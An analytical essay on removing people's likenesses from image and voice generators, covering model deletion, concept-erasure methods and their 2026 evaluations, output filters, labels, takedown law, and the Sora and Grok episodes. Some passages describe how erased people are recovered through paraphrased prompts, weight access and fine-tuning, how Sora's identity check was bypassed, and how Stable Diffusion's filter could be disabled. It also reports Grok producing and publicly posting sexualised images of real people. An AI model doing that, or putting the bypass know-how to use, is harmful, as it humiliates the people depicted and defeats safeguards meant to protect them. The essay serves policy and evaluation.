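Consent checks come too late for an actor whose pictures a developer has already used to train a base model. If the actor then objects, the developer can delete the model, train a new one without the actor's pictures, or edit the weights so that the actor's name no longer produces the actor's face. Editing takes seconds or minutes, but its effects are much harder to determine than those of deletion and retraining, which are drastic but have fairly clear results.

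Deleting an adapter trained on one person, or the numerical summary that a voice service keeps of one speaker, is the easy case because it affects no one else. Deleting a base model would also discard what it learned from pictures of millions of other people, most of whom have not complained.

### Deleting the whole model

American regulators have made companies delete models built from people's faces. The best-known case concerned Everalbum, whose app, Ever, stored customers' photographs and videos. In February 2017 the company added face recognition to organise them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, alleged that Everalbum had told customers it would use face recognition only if they switched it on. In fact the company had switched it on for everybody outside three American states and the European Union. It had also kept the pictures of people who closed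 their accounts, after promising to delete them.

The settlement, which became final in 2021, required Everalbum to delete the pictures from closed accounts and the models it had developed with customers' pictures, including pictures from customers who had kept their accounts. Washington Legal Foundation (2021) quotes the order as covering "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from the app's users, and thinks it was the first FTC settlement of its kind. The commission had previously let companies keep technology built from wrongly obtained data. In a statement published with the settlement and reported by the World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, then-commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that Everalbum should "forfeit the fruits of its deception".

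Taken literally, "in whole or in part" would require deleting a base model because its training data included one person's pictures. But Everalbum had broken promises to its own customers, while a developer who scrapes the web has usually promised nothing to the people in the pictures. The FTC has since used the remedy without relying only on a broken promise. In December 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition unfairly on shoppers, and the resulting order required Rite Aid to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Both cases concerned systems for recognising faces, so they are weak precedents for deleting an image generator because one actor objects.

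The European right to erasure probably doesn't require deleting a whole model at one person's request. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, consider that reading likely to be extreme and overbroad. That seems right, since the loss to the model's other users would be out of proportion to one person's share of the data.

Deletion also removes only the copies that the company controls, so if it has published the weights, other people will still have them. Outsiders can't easily check that a company has deleted a private model. Everalbum had to report on its compliance after a year, and according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*, the FTC agreed to publish the report after the World Privacy Forum asked it to. A regulator that orders deletion should require at least a public compliance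 report, a list of every model the company trained on the data, and a list of everyone who received a copy.

### Retraining without the person's pictures

Unlearning refers to methods that make a trained model forget something. Researchers often call retraining from scratch its "gold standard", because pictures left out of the new training run cannot influence the new weights. The drawback is the cost of training a base model again. A developer can spread that cost by collecting removal requests and leaving all those pictures out of its next model, which it would probably have trained anyway. The actor then has to wait, and the old model may stay in use in the meantime.

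Developers can reduce the computation needed for retraining if they plan for it. For example, they can split the data into parts and train a separate model on each, so that they only have to retrain one model when someone asks to be removed. Bogen and colleagues point out that developers can't add such a procedure after ordinary training, and that these methods still take a great deal of computation for large generative models. Faster methods adjust the old weights and come with a mathematical proof that the result resembles a retrained model. Researchers have developed nearly all of these for software that sorts things into categories, such as cats and dogs, and the methods don't transfer easily to software that generates pictures.

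Another weakness of retraining is that the developer has to decide what to leave out and then find it. Even a search that finds nearly all of the actor's pictures may leave enough for the new model to learn the face again. It is also unclear which pictures to remove. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a developer removing Spider-Man should also remove photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes. They also show that the image generator CommonCanvas could draw Mickey Mouse even though he appeared in its training data only in people's own photographs. A model could similarly learn the actor's face from film posters, magazine covers and screenshots.

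If the private person objects to the use of the 20 photographs, retraining the model without them fully resolves that objection, but it would make almost no difference to what the model can draw.

### Removal and suppression

Bogen and colleagues distinguish two aims that people often confuse: removal, which takes away the influence of particular training data on the weights, and suppression, which makes the model or the service around it less likely to produce certain outputs. They class edits to a trained model as suppression, along with filters, because the data has already influenced the weights and an edit isn't guaranteed to remove that influence.

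Removing a person's data from a model does not guarantee that the model will never output it. A developer can delete every record of a telephone number, retrain, and still get a model that produces the number by chance, because it has learned what telephone numbers look like. Suppressing a model's output also doesn't ensure that the underlying information is gone. A developer can edit a model until it no longer responds to an actor's name, while much of what it learned about the actor's face remains in the weights.

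If the actor mainly wants to prevent fake pictures, good suppression may be enough. If a law requires the developer to remove the data, Bogen and colleagues think suppression would probably not comply. Suppression also doesn't help someone who objects to their pictures being used at all, because the developer has already used them.

### How concept erasure works

Concept erasure breaks the connection between a name and a face, since a developer can't look up the actor in the weights and delete the entry as they could in a database. Three methods from 2023 and 2024 introduced most of the ideas that researchers still build on.

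The first, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), uses the fact that an image generator can estimate the noise in a picture with or without a caption. Let $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ be the original model's estimate when the caption $c$ is the actor's name, and $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ its estimate with an empty caption. The difference between them is what the name contributes. ESD trains a copy of the model, with weights $\theta'$, to meet this target:

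$$\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t,c)\;\approx\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\big]$$

The positive number $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. With $\eta=0$, the copy would treat the name like an empty caption, while with a larger value the name steers the picture away from the actor's face. The model itself generates the noisy pictures for this training, so the developer doesn't need photographs of the actor.

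Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no repeated training. Inside an image generator, a network called the text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers. Layers called cross-attention then multiply those lists by tables of weights and use the results to guide the picture. UCE changes only these tables. Let $W$ be the original table, $W'$ the new one, $e$ the numbers for the actor's name, $a$ the numbers for a neutral phrase such as "a person", and $p$ the numbers for anything the developer wants to protect. UCE chooses $W'$ to minimise

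$$\sum_{e}\lVert W'e-Wa\rVert^2+\sum_{p}\lVert W'p-Wp\rVert^2$$

The first sum makes each erased name act like the neutral phrase, and the second keeps the protected names working as before. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so a formula gives the answer directly:

$$W'=\Big(\sum_{e} Wa\,e^{\top}+\sum_{p} Wp\,p^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{e} e\,e^{\top}+\sum_{p} p\,p^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists if the protected list is varied enough. The whole edit takes about two seconds.

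The formula also explains why erasing one person can damage another. Suppose the protected names are spread evenly in all directions, with total strength $\lambda$. For some other name with numbers $q$, the edit then changes the result by

$$W'q-Wq=\frac{e^{\top}q}{\lambda+\lVert e\rVert^2}\,W(a-e)$$

The factor $e^{\top}q$ measures how much the two names overlap. A name with no overlap is unaffected, while a similar one moves part of the way towards "a person".

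MACE, a 2024 method, was designed to erase up to 100 concepts at once. It first edits the model's cross-attention weights so that the words around a name stop carrying information about the person. It then trains a LoRA adapter for each name, using generated pictures in which software has marked where the person appears. This training stops the name from influencing the marked area. Finally, it merges the adapters into the model.

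### What the 2026 tests found

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) retrains only the text encoder and leaves the image-generating part of the model unchanged. It pairs prompts that name the actor with similar prompts that don't. It trains a second network to identify from the encoder's output which kind of prompt the encoder received, and trains the encoder to prevent this. The training also keeps the encoder's output for prompts that don't name the actor close to the original. If this works, the rest of the model receives much the same information whether or not the prompt names the actor.

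They prove a limit on the remaining risk:

$$R_{\text{name}}\le R_{\text{neutral}}+\tfrac12 d$$

Here $R_{\text{name}}$ is the chance that a prompt naming the actor still produces the actor, $R_{\text{neutral}}$ is the same chance for the neutral prompts, and $d$ measures how well the best available test can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The guarantee covers only prompts like those that define $R_{\text{name}}$, so it doesn't cover prompts that describe the actor in an unexpected way.

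The researchers erased one, five and then ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each time, they generated 250 pictures using the erased names and 2,500 using the names of 100 other celebrities, then identified the faces with celebrity-recognition software. The software recognised the erased people in fewer than 1 per cent of their pictures. It correctly identified the other 100 in 89.8 per cent of theirs before any erasure, 89.7 per cent after one erasure and 82.6 per cent after ten, a drop of about seven percentage points. A developer with thousands of removal requests can't assume from these results that the method would still work.

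The result is also less certain for each person than for the group, because each of the ten people erased had only 25 test pictures. Even if the software recognises nobody in 25 pictures, the true recognition rate for that person could plausibly be as high as 11 per cent. An actor would get more assurance from a test of several hundred pictures generated from their name.

A rival method, GLoCE, adds a small module for each erased person, which acts only when the picture being generated seems to show that person. It hardly affected pictures of the other celebrities, but the software still recognised the erased people in 5.2 per cent of pictures after five or ten erasures. The extra modules make generation about 20 per cent slower.

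#### An old base model

The main tests with real people in all five 2026 studies used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. People can still download it, and researchers still use it as a standard test model, which makes their results easy to compare. But it is a poor guide to what people now use to make replicas, since the 4chan study described earlier linked many replicas to later models.

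Farashah and colleagues did test newer models, but on nudity and artistic styles rather than people. On three sets of prompts written to get round safeguards, their method reduced the average rate of nude pictures from 93 to 1 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.4, and from 43 to 7 per cent on version 3.5. On Flux the rate fell from 66 to 25 per cent with no new training, although many of the remaining detections were false alarms. A developer who cites a test on version 1.4 should therefore repeat it on the model it offers.

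### When no face counts as success

Recognition software can fail to find the actor because the picture shows somebody else or because it shows nobody, and the usual score counts both as success. Farashah and colleagues therefore measured how many of the pictures generated from erased names contained a detectable face. The share was at least 96.8 per cent for their own method and above 98 per cent for UCE and GLoCE, but only 66 to 74 per cent for ESD.

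A fairer score divides the share of pictures in which the software recognises the person by the share that contain a face. If an edited model draws a face in 70 per cent of pictures and the software recognises the actor in 7 per cent, the score is 10 per cent. A model that draws an empty room when given the actor's name may still satisfy the actor, who only wants the fakes to stop. But the missing faces suggest that the edit has damaged more than the model's ability to draw the actor, and the actor's face could return if a user words the prompt differently.

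Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues ran into the same problem in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026). Their method leaves the model's weights unchanged. As the text encoder processes a prompt, the method measures how strongly each word points towards the erased person and subtracts only that amount. They erased eight celebrities and used face-measurement software to compare pictures from before and after. Average similarity was 0.16 for the erased people and 0.76 for people related to them. These averages are incomplete evidence of precise erasure because they leave out pictures in which the software found no face, which made up 20.8 per cent of the erased people's pictures and 3.4 per cent of the related people's.

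The comparison pictures came from the unedited model, so the test measures how much the model's version of a person changed. That version can be inconsistent even before editing. Across different prompts, the unedited model's pictures of the same celebrity had similarity scores from about 0.15 to 0.66. For a celebrity near the bottom of that range, a score of 0.16 after erasure would be very little evidence that the erasure worked. A developer should first show that the original model drew the person reliably, and then have people who know the person look at the edited results.

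### Damage to other people

Erasure can look successful if nobody checks what else it has changed. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Farashah and colleagues, 2026) uses a difficult test in which the model is asked for a picture of two celebrities, only one of whom has been erased. The erased person was Anna Kendrick, Elon Musk or Bill Clinton, and the table gives the averages of the three results. ESD appears twice because it can train either the cross-attention layers or the other layers. NLCE is the method the paper proposes.

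| Method | Erased person still recognised | Other person still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| ESD (cross-attention layers) | 10% | 55% |
| ESD (other layers) | under 1% | 26% |
| UCE | under 1% | 58% |
| MACE | 6% | 71% |
| GLoCE | under 1% | 95% |
| NLCE | under 1% | 95% |

The second version of ESD erased people almost perfectly but usually spoiled the other person too. GLoCE and NLCE did much better because they locate the part of the picture where the erased person would appear and concentrate the change there. NLCE also restores some of what the erased name shares with similar names.

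Shi and colleagues also erased ten dog breeds at once, a useful stand-in for erasing people who look alike. Afterwards the software recognised the remaining breeds in only 1.5 per cent of MACE's pictures and 10 per cent of UCE's. It recognised them in 92 per cent of NLCE's pictures, but it also still recognised the erased breeds in 27 per cent. When the things to erase closely resemble the things to keep, a developer may have to accept either incomplete erasure or damage to what should be kept.

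*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) introduces CARE, a method meant to reduce this conflict. CARE records how the model represents a few people it should keep, works out what the target's representation has in common with theirs, and removes mainly the part that isn't shared. Erasing Bruce Lee with CARE changed pictures of Tom Cruise far less than doing so with MACE, another erasure method. On a standard measure of difference between sets of pictures, where lower is better, CARE scored 5.9 and MACE 71.2, although the MACE figure came from an earlier study. CARE takes about 22 seconds to prepare ten erasures and generate ten pictures.

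The results depend heavily on which other people are protected. When Upman and colleagues protected people closely related to the target, the erasure became weaker, because the method treated part of the target's own appearance as something to keep. In a family of actors, for example, protecting a sister while erasing her brother might leave some of his face in the model, but leaving her unprotected might spoil the model's pictures of her.

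Damage to the model's depictions of other people is still not a strong reason to refuse erasure. A celebrity whom the model draws badly after someone else's request has lost little, and may even be pleased. The damage matters more to users with a legitimate reason to depict the remaining people, such as satirists, and to customers if the model draws faces badly in general. The developer should test the edit on the target's relatives, colleagues and lookalikes and, because the edit acts on the name, on people with the same first name or surname. Shivam and colleagues chose four related people for each target, but often by profession, so that Barack Obama's group, for instance, included Abraham Lincoln.

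### How an erased person can return

A prompt can describe a person without naming them. Shivam and colleagues measured how strongly their method responds to descriptions of Elon Musk that leave out his name. "CEO of Tesla" produced 63 per cent of the signal that his name did, and "Founded SpaceX" produced 55 per cent. Bill Gates, whom the edit was meant to leave unchanged, produced only a weak signal. Because the method subtracts in proportion to the signal, it makes a weaker correction for these descriptions than for Musk's name. A tester should therefore try the actor's roles, famous scenes, nicknames and common misspellings, and compare the results with the original model's images for the same prompts.

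Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearn in Context*, suggest why erasing only a name is fragile. They added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt "a photo of Church". With a moderate amount of noise, image-recognition software still listed a church among its five best guesses for 91 per cent of the resulting pictures. Many nearby sets of numbers therefore produce the same thing, and an edit aimed at one may miss the others. They instead train the model on the name in many everyday situations, teaching it, for example, to treat "Henry Cavill waving" like a neutral person waving. Because the waving is the same in both prompts, the training concentrates on the identity.

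They tested this by erasing ten celebrities at once and having another AI model rate from 0 to 100 how closely the pictures resembled them. With ESD, the average rating fell from 11.8 to 5.5 when they added the everyday situations, and the model also drew other celebrities better. With UCE, the erasure improved, but the pictures of other celebrities got worse.

Deliberate attempts to recover an erased person are a harder test. Pham and colleagues tried one such attack on their ten-celebrity models. It raised the resemblance rating from 13.6 to 39.6 when the celebrities had been erased with a method called AP. With training in everyday situations, the rating under attack was only 14.9. Farashah and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the weights of models with ten people erased. The erased people reappeared in 92 per cent of pictures with ESD, 76 per cent with UCE, 38 per cent with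 GLoCE, 6 per cent with each of two other methods and 4 per cent with the researchers' own method. Each figure comes from 50 pictures, so the difference between 4 and 6 per cent is one picture.

These results show that several methods left the ability to draw the actor largely in place and only made it harder to reach, though ordinary users may not recover the actor this often. This supports Bogen and colleagues' decision to class such edits as suppression. It also makes publication of the weights very important, because an outside user can't inspect the weights or remove the edit while the model stays on a company's own servers. Shivam and colleagues say their method is meant for hosted services and does not resist people who control the software. TEA's edit is in the weights, but only in the text encoder, so it protects the actor only while people keep using the altered encoder.

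#### Further fine-tuning

Anyone with published weights can also train them further. Farashah and colleagues did not study attacks of this kind, and none of the other four studies reports a rate for them with real people. There is good reason to expect erasure to fail against them, because *The Illusion of Unlearning* (George and colleagues, 2025), a study of earlier methods, found that erased concepts can return even when somebody fine-tunes a model on unrelated material. Restoring the actor deliberately is easier, since 20 photographs are enough to train an adapter for a person the base model never learned to depict. Even perfect removal would therefore leave the actor as exposed to such adapters as a private person is.

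A developer that publishes weights should therefore not describe a person as removed until it has tested whether the person's likeness returns after two kinds of further training. One is ordinary training on pictures of other things, which many users will do with no bad intent. The other is training on a few pictures of the erased person, which the developer should compare with the same training on a person the model never learned. If the model learns the erased person from far fewer pictures or training steps, the weights probably still contained something about that person. If both people take the same amount of training, the erasure has done about as much as anyone could expect.

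#### Reference photographs

None of the five studies tested whether erasure stops a model from imitating a supplied photograph, and there is little reason to think it would. ESD, UCE and the newer methods change what happens when a prompt names or describes somebody. In reference conditioning, the model takes the face from the photograph and copies it using a general ability that these methods are designed to preserve. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which a user's prompt supplies the removed information again and the model behaves as if nothing had been removed.

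A developer who claims to have removed a person from a model should say whether they tested it with reference photographs and, if so, which tools they used. This is the only removal test that matters much for a private person, because the base model never connected their name with their face, so name-based erasure has nothing to undo.

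## Protecting people only at output

Neither a filter on training data nor concept erasure helps a private person if a user supplies the photograph. A check on the finished picture can help, because it doesn't depend on how the model got the likeness. Partly for this reason, some people would leave training unrestricted and control only what a model produces and what people do with it.

### The case for waiting until there is a replica

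Someone who complains about a replica can show it to a court. The judge can see whom it depicts and what it shows them doing, and nobody has to prove which of several billion pictures the developer used or what the model's weights contain. A famous actor and a private person can make the same complaint, even though the base model learned only the actor's face.

A court can also consider the context of a finished replica. A realistic video of a politician taking a bribe could be a comedy sketch or a fraud meant to swing an election, depending mostly on how its maker presents it to viewers. A developer choosing training data can't take that into account, and leaving the politician out of the data would make the sketch as hard to produce as the fraud.

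Output rules also disrupt other users less. Blocking requests for the actor doesn't degrade the model's pictures of the actor's relatives, as erasure sometimes does. If the actor later agrees to appear in a film, the operator can lift the block for that studio the same day.

The U.S. Copyright Office tied liability to distribution because it considered distribution the conduct likely to cause harm. People might make a replica as an artistic experiment or for private entertainment, which the office thought ordinarily harmless. It accepted that a maker could still be liable if they knew of a plan to distribute the replica, or if making it broke another law, as with child sexual abuse material. It also advised that if Congress did decide to penalise creation, it should include a defence for reasonable private uses.

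Under the office's proposal, a distributor would be liable only if they actually knew that the picture was a replica of a particular person and that the person hadn't authorised it. This protects people who pass on a fake in good faith, and users whose invented character happens to look like a stranger. The office rejected a stricter test that required intent to deceive, because some people use replicas to harass someone or make money without meaning to deceive anyone. To protect free speech, it preferred to have courts balance the interests in each case rather than apply a fixed list of exemptions. That is more flexible, but satirists would find it harder to know in advance what is allowed.

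The main difficulty is timing. An output filter can block a replica before anyone sees it, but usually has access only to the prompt, any uploaded files and the result. A court can also consider the context in which the replica was published, but by then thousands of people may have seen it.

### Refusing names and checking uploads

The simplest output control refuses any prompt that contains a name on a list. A better version uses a language model to detect requests for real people, so it can catch "CEO of Tesla" as well as "Elon Musk". The operator can also block only some depictions of a person, for instance by allowing images of a politician at a lectern but not in handcuffs.

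Name checks work well for the actor, but they do almost nothing for the private person, whom the model very probably couldn't draw by name anyway. They also do almost nothing for the voice performer if a user uploads a recording without saying whose it is.

Checks on uploads fill some of that gap, because a service can refuse to sexualise any real person in a photograph without knowing who that person is. But that rule won't stop a user from generating an image of the private person shoplifting. That request looks much like one made as a joke between friends, and the service can't tell whether the person in the photograph would mind.

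### Matching results against enrolled people

A service can also check whether a result looks or sounds like someone who has asked for protection, even when the prompt names nobody. People enrol by supplying pictures or recordings, which software turns into lists of numbers called templates. The software then makes a template of each generated face or voice and compares it with the enrolled templates. If two are similar enough, the service can withhold the result or ask the user for proof of permission.

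In October 2025, YouTube began offering creators in its partner programme a similar check on uploaded videos. Creators verify their identity with an official document and a short video of their face. The software looks for that face in other people's uploads, and the creator decides whether to request removal, so a false match doesn't automatically take down somebody's video.

False matches are a serious problem on a long list. Let $f$ be the chance that one comparison wrongly reports a match, and $N$ the number of people enrolled. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that a picture of someone who isn't enrolled produces at least one false match is

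$$P = 1-(1-f)^N \approx 1-e^{-fN}.$$

With one false match per million comparisons and a million people enrolled, $fN$ is 1 and $P$ is about 63 per cent. A service that blocked every match would therefore block most pictures of people who had never enrolled and most pictures of invented faces. To reduce $P$ to 1 per cent, the service would need software with about one false match per 100 million comparisons, or a list of about 10,000 people.

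Real comparisons aren't independent, because an ordinary-looking face may resemble dozens of people on the list while an unusual one resembles nobody. The share of pictures with a false match could then be well below 63 per cent, but the same users would get refusals repeatedly. The American standards agency NIST found in 2019 that many face-recognition programs made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others, so the refusals would probably also be unfair.

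The operator can require a closer resemblance before the software reports a match, but the software will then miss more genuine replicas, especially faces in profile or in poor light. A better remedy is to compare each result with fewer people. If the prompt names an actor, the software only needs to check the result against that actor's template, and the chance of a false match falls back to one in a million. Searching the full list makes more sense for a few thousand performers than for a whole population.

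Matching also leaves out everyone who hasn't enrolled, which will include most private people. A correct match shows only who is in the picture, so a service that blocks all matches will also block satire.

### Labels

A label leaves the replica in circulation but tells people that it is artificial. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required a visible label on deepfakes and a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks. A company that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

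The machine-readable mark is probably the more useful of the two, because a platform can detect it automatically and add its own visible label. But a screenshot usually loses information stored alongside the picture, and editing can damage a mark hidden in the pixels. People who want to deceive have the most reason to remove marks. The duty to label a deepfake also doesn't apply to purely personal, non-professional use, which probably exempts a teenager who fakes a video of a classmate.

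*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an exception for clearly artistic or satirical works, although the AI Act still requires their makers to disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work. This compromise is sensible if the aim is to prevent deception, but labels do little against humiliation, or against a voice performer's loss of work when a client knowingly uses a clone of their voice.

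### Getting a published replica removed

Once a replica is online, the person depicted usually has to ask a platform to remove it. The Copyright Office thought platforms were often in the best position to stop the harm, since whoever posted the replica may be anonymous. It proposed protecting platforms from liability if they quickly remove a replica after a reliable notice. It also proposed excluding replicas from Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from most claims over what their users post. Music companies had complained that some platforms cited Section 230 when refusing to remove AI imitations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, replied that platforms facing expensive lawsuits are "likely to cave to censorious demands".

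Another dispute was over whether platforms should have to keep a replica from reappearing after removal, as Warner Music Group wanted. A platform can do this fairly easily for exact copies by keeping a digital fingerprint of the file. Recognising a new video of the same person is much harder and requires likeness matching, which is prone to errors.

#### The Take It Down Act

Congress has so far imposed a removal duty only for intimate images, through the Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025. The act also makes it a crime to knowingly publish such images of an identifiable person without consent, subject to certain conditions and exceptions. The crime covers real images and AI-made ones that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child.

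Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have also had to offer a way to request removal. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, must identify the image, state in good faith that it was published without consent, and provide a signature and contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty, and the Act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores their requests.

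This is an improvement for private people, who don't need to be famous, hire a lawyer or find out who made the image. A 2024 experiment shows why a legal deadline matters. Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as copyright infringements and half as non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but had removed none of the others after three weeks. American copyright law already gave platforms a strong reason to act on notices, and the Take It Down Act now gives them one for intimate images too.

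The Act doesn't cover a fake advertisement with the actor, a clone of the performer's voice or an image of the private person in a bikini. It also doesn't cover images that someone has made but not published. False notices are another risk, because the Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith and, unlike American copyright law, gives the uploader no formal way to have it restored.

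#### Removal in Europe

In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets anyone report illegal content, but they have to explain precisely why it is illegal. The Danish bill would give them a clear right to cite, but Karttunen points out that very large platforms would have to block the content only within Denmark, so people elsewhere could still see it.

Takedown puts the work on the victim, who has to find each copy and report it. Regulators are starting to expect platforms to do more themselves. Ofcom (2026), the British online safety regulator, warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading. Platforms can't apply such measures to private messages without examining everyone's messages, so they will always miss some copies.

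### Sora and consent by default

OpenAI's Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, combined several of these controls. It opened by invitation on 30 September 2025 and passed a million downloads in less than five days. To appear in videos, users recorded a short clip of themselves reading out numbers, which the app turned into a "cameo". They chose who could use their cameo and could later withdraw permission or delete videos that included them. OpenAI said it would block videos of living public figures made without a cameo, and at launch the app also rejected uploaded photographs that showed people realistically.

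These rules were fairly strict, but they didn't always work. Some early videos imitated the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent. On 20 October, Cranston, OpenAI, SAG-AFTRA and several talent agency groups published a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, also reported getting past the app's identity check within 24 hours by imitating well-known people.

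OpenAI required living people to opt in before users could depict them, but it let users depict historical figures without anyone's permission. Some users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr. In mid-October, OpenAI blocked videos of King at his estate's request and said that representatives of recently deceased public figures could make the same request.

Sora shows how quickly an operator can change an output control. OpenAI could block King for every user without retraining the model, whereas removing him from the weights would have been slow and uncertain. But it seems to have discovered the gaps in its controls mainly because famous people and their families complained, and a private person would have found it much harder to get the company's attention. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing the app, so there is little evidence of how well the controls would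 have worked over several years.

### Grok and the operator's choice

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began replying to people's photographs with requests for Grok to undress the people shown or put them in sexual poses. Grok generated the altered pictures and posted them publicly in one step, so the people depicted had no chance to object before publication.

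The non-profit AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. According to Computer Weekly, 53 per cent of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of those showed people presenting as women. The sample came from one unusual week, so it doesn't show what people normally did with Grok.

Regulators reacted quickly but have been slow to reach decisions. Ofcom opened an investigation of X on 12 January 2026. Three days later, it reported that X said it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of qualifying worldwide revenue, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. In February, Ofcom also pointed out that Britain's Online Safety Act does not cover all AI chatbots. The Act mainly covers services where users share material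 with each other, so a chatbot that sends a picture only to the user who requested it can fall outside the Act.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in January and had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) wrote about it in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. EU law requires X to assess the risks its services create, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites press reports, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

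A rule on training wouldn't have prevented this, because the users supplied the photographs. Only a check at the moment of use could have stopped Grok from producing the pictures. X announced a fix within about three weeks, which suggests that it could have had better safeguards from the start. The case therefore supports output controls, and it is also a good reason to make them mandatory. But blocking new pictures doesn't remove existing ones. In June, after the fix, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that had found explicit AI-generated material still on the platform.

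### Models that people run themselves

OpenAI and xAI could change their controls because the models ran on the companies' own computers. Checks on prompts, uploads and results are separate programs that run alongside a model, so someone who has downloaded the model's weights can run it without them. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for sexual images that users could switch off by changing a line or two of code.

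This affects a large share of the harm, since most of the sexual videos in Cui and colleagues' 4chan study apparently came from downloadable models. Platforms can still remove such videos after someone posts them, and the police can investigate the maker, but no company can refuse a request made to a downloaded model.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model's output. If an actor complains about the use of their likeness, the developer can't promise to block the actor's name, as the operator of an online service can. It has to build any protection into the weights before publishing them, and users may still be able to undo it.

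### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU has banned certain tools for making sexual replicas since 2 December 2026. The ban followed the outrage over Grok, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). It regulates a system's purpose and its provider's safeguards against misuse, so it applies earlier than a rule on published images would, but it doesn't limit what a model may learn.

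The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A provider may not put such a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make this material, as with an app that advertises undressing people. The ban also applies if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can get "without requiring significant technical modification", and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. This second rule could cover an ordinary image generator.

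The regulation lets providers choose their safeguards. Its examples include cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering prompts and results, and acting on reports of abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Providers must also respond when they learn of misuse. An app for people who want sexual images of themselves can stay on the market if it has a reliable way to collect and prove consent.

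The ban doesn't cover every kind of picture involved in the scandal that prompted it. It excludes realistic pictures of partly nude people that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity, so it probably doesn't cover many of the pictures of people in "minimal attire" that AI Forensics counted, however humiliating they were. It also doesn't cover non-sexual replicas of the actor or the voice performer.

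The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky explains, it is whichever is lower. A nudification business with a turnover of €1 million would face a fine of at most €70,000, which may not deter it. Pressuring the companies that help users find these apps could work better. On the first day of the ban, Stanciuc reports, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how nudification apps reach people through their services and what the companies had done about it.

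The regulation is less clear about downloadable models. Which corrections count as reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases the system, including whether it is open source. But the regulation doesn't specify whether loading somebody else's adapter is a "significant technical modification". If it is, the developer of a base model has little responsibility for what users do with adapters. Someone who publishes only an adapter could also argue that the file is not a complete AI system. The operator of a website that lets visitors generate pictures with the adapter could not make that argument.

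Stanciuc writes that the ban also covers anyone who uses an app to make such images. That is probably too broad, because the AI Act generally exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. If a classmate used a downloaded model at home to turn a photograph of the private person into a fake nude, the case would then be left to national criminal law, which in some countries applies only once the classmate shares the picture.

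## Facts, writing styles and simulated personas in language models

A language model can make statements about a person, imitate their writing style, or answer as though it were them, all without reproducing their face or voice. Only the last, a *persona*, clearly falls under likeness and personality rights, because it uses the person's name and identity. Someone who objects to a false statement would normally turn to defamation or data protection law. A writing style has hardly any protection of its own.

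### False statements about people

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025) to the Norwegian data protection authority, the answer correctly gave his home town and number of sons. Those details make the story more believable to people who know him. They are less convincing as evidence that the model had learned about him, because his home town, Trondheim, is one of Norway's largest cities and an easy guess.

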